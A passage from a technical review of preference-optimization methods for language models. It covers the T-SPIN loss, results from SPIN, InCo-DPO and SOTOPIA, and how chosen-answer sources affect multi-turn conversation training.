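$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y')}\right) - \kappa\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y')}{\pi_\theta(y_0)}\right)$$

The first term ranks the demonstration above the latest model's answer. The second, with strength $\kappa$, ranks the latest model's answer above the original model's. This second comparison still gives a training signal when the first provides little.

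Without a reference model, the loss depends on the initial gap in log-probability between the two responses. In the earlier example, the demonstration starts at −40 and the model's own answer at −12. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the first margin is −2.8 and the pair's weight is 0.94, compared with one half in DPO. Training therefore keeps raising the demonstration's probability relative to the model's answer until the demonstration is more probable. This suits an unfamiliar demonstration, but the loss uses total log-probability, so a long demonstration may remain less probable than a short answer even when each of its tokens is just as probable.

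Wang, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B on 50,000 UltraChat examples. T-SPIN outperformed SPIN, improved more steadily over the rounds and kept the demonstrations more probable than the model's answers. With a quarter of the examples, it also matched or beat SFT on the full training set. T-SPIN changes the loss and adds the historical answers, but its chosen text comes from the same source as SPIN's.

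### Applying the results to conversations

None of these studies changes only who wrote the chosen answer. The experiments with InCo-DPO, SIMPLEMIX and two-stage training change the source of both the chosen and rejected answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* changes the quality of one side at a time, and SPIN and T-SPIN always use the dataset's text as the chosen answer. The SOTOPIA comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of who wrote the chosen answer. In it, the agent learned less from GPT-4-turbo's conversations than from its own, even though GPT-4-turbo's were rated higher.

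A single answer is complete when the judge scores it, so the policy has nothing left to do. When a pair covers only part of a conversation, improving the chosen text improves the policy only if the policy can continue from the chosen turn, and the WebShop and ScienceWorld trials showed that it often cannot. Sun and colleagues could add this condition to their test by letting the policy finish the conversation after each candidate turn, but this would take many more model calls and have to be repeated as the policy improved.

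The distinction between tasks with right answers and open-ended tasks seems less likely to carry over to multi-turn conversations. SOTOPIA's negotiations are open-ended, yet self-sampled text did better on them. InCo-DPO's borrowed openings are also harder to extend to whole turns. A few borrowed words rarely commit the policy to a plan it cannot finish, but a whole opening turn changes the user's reply and everything after it.

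The cancellation between unfiltered samples also holds for whole trajectories. The environment's or user's replies do not depend directly on the policy's parameters, so the average gradient over complete attempts is still zero. If the rejected attempts are a fresh random sample of failures, pushing down their probability again lowers the total probability of failing. As with ETO, training on any one failed conversation still penalises its good turns. Identifying which turns caused the failure requires averaging over many attempts, including successful ones that share the good turns.
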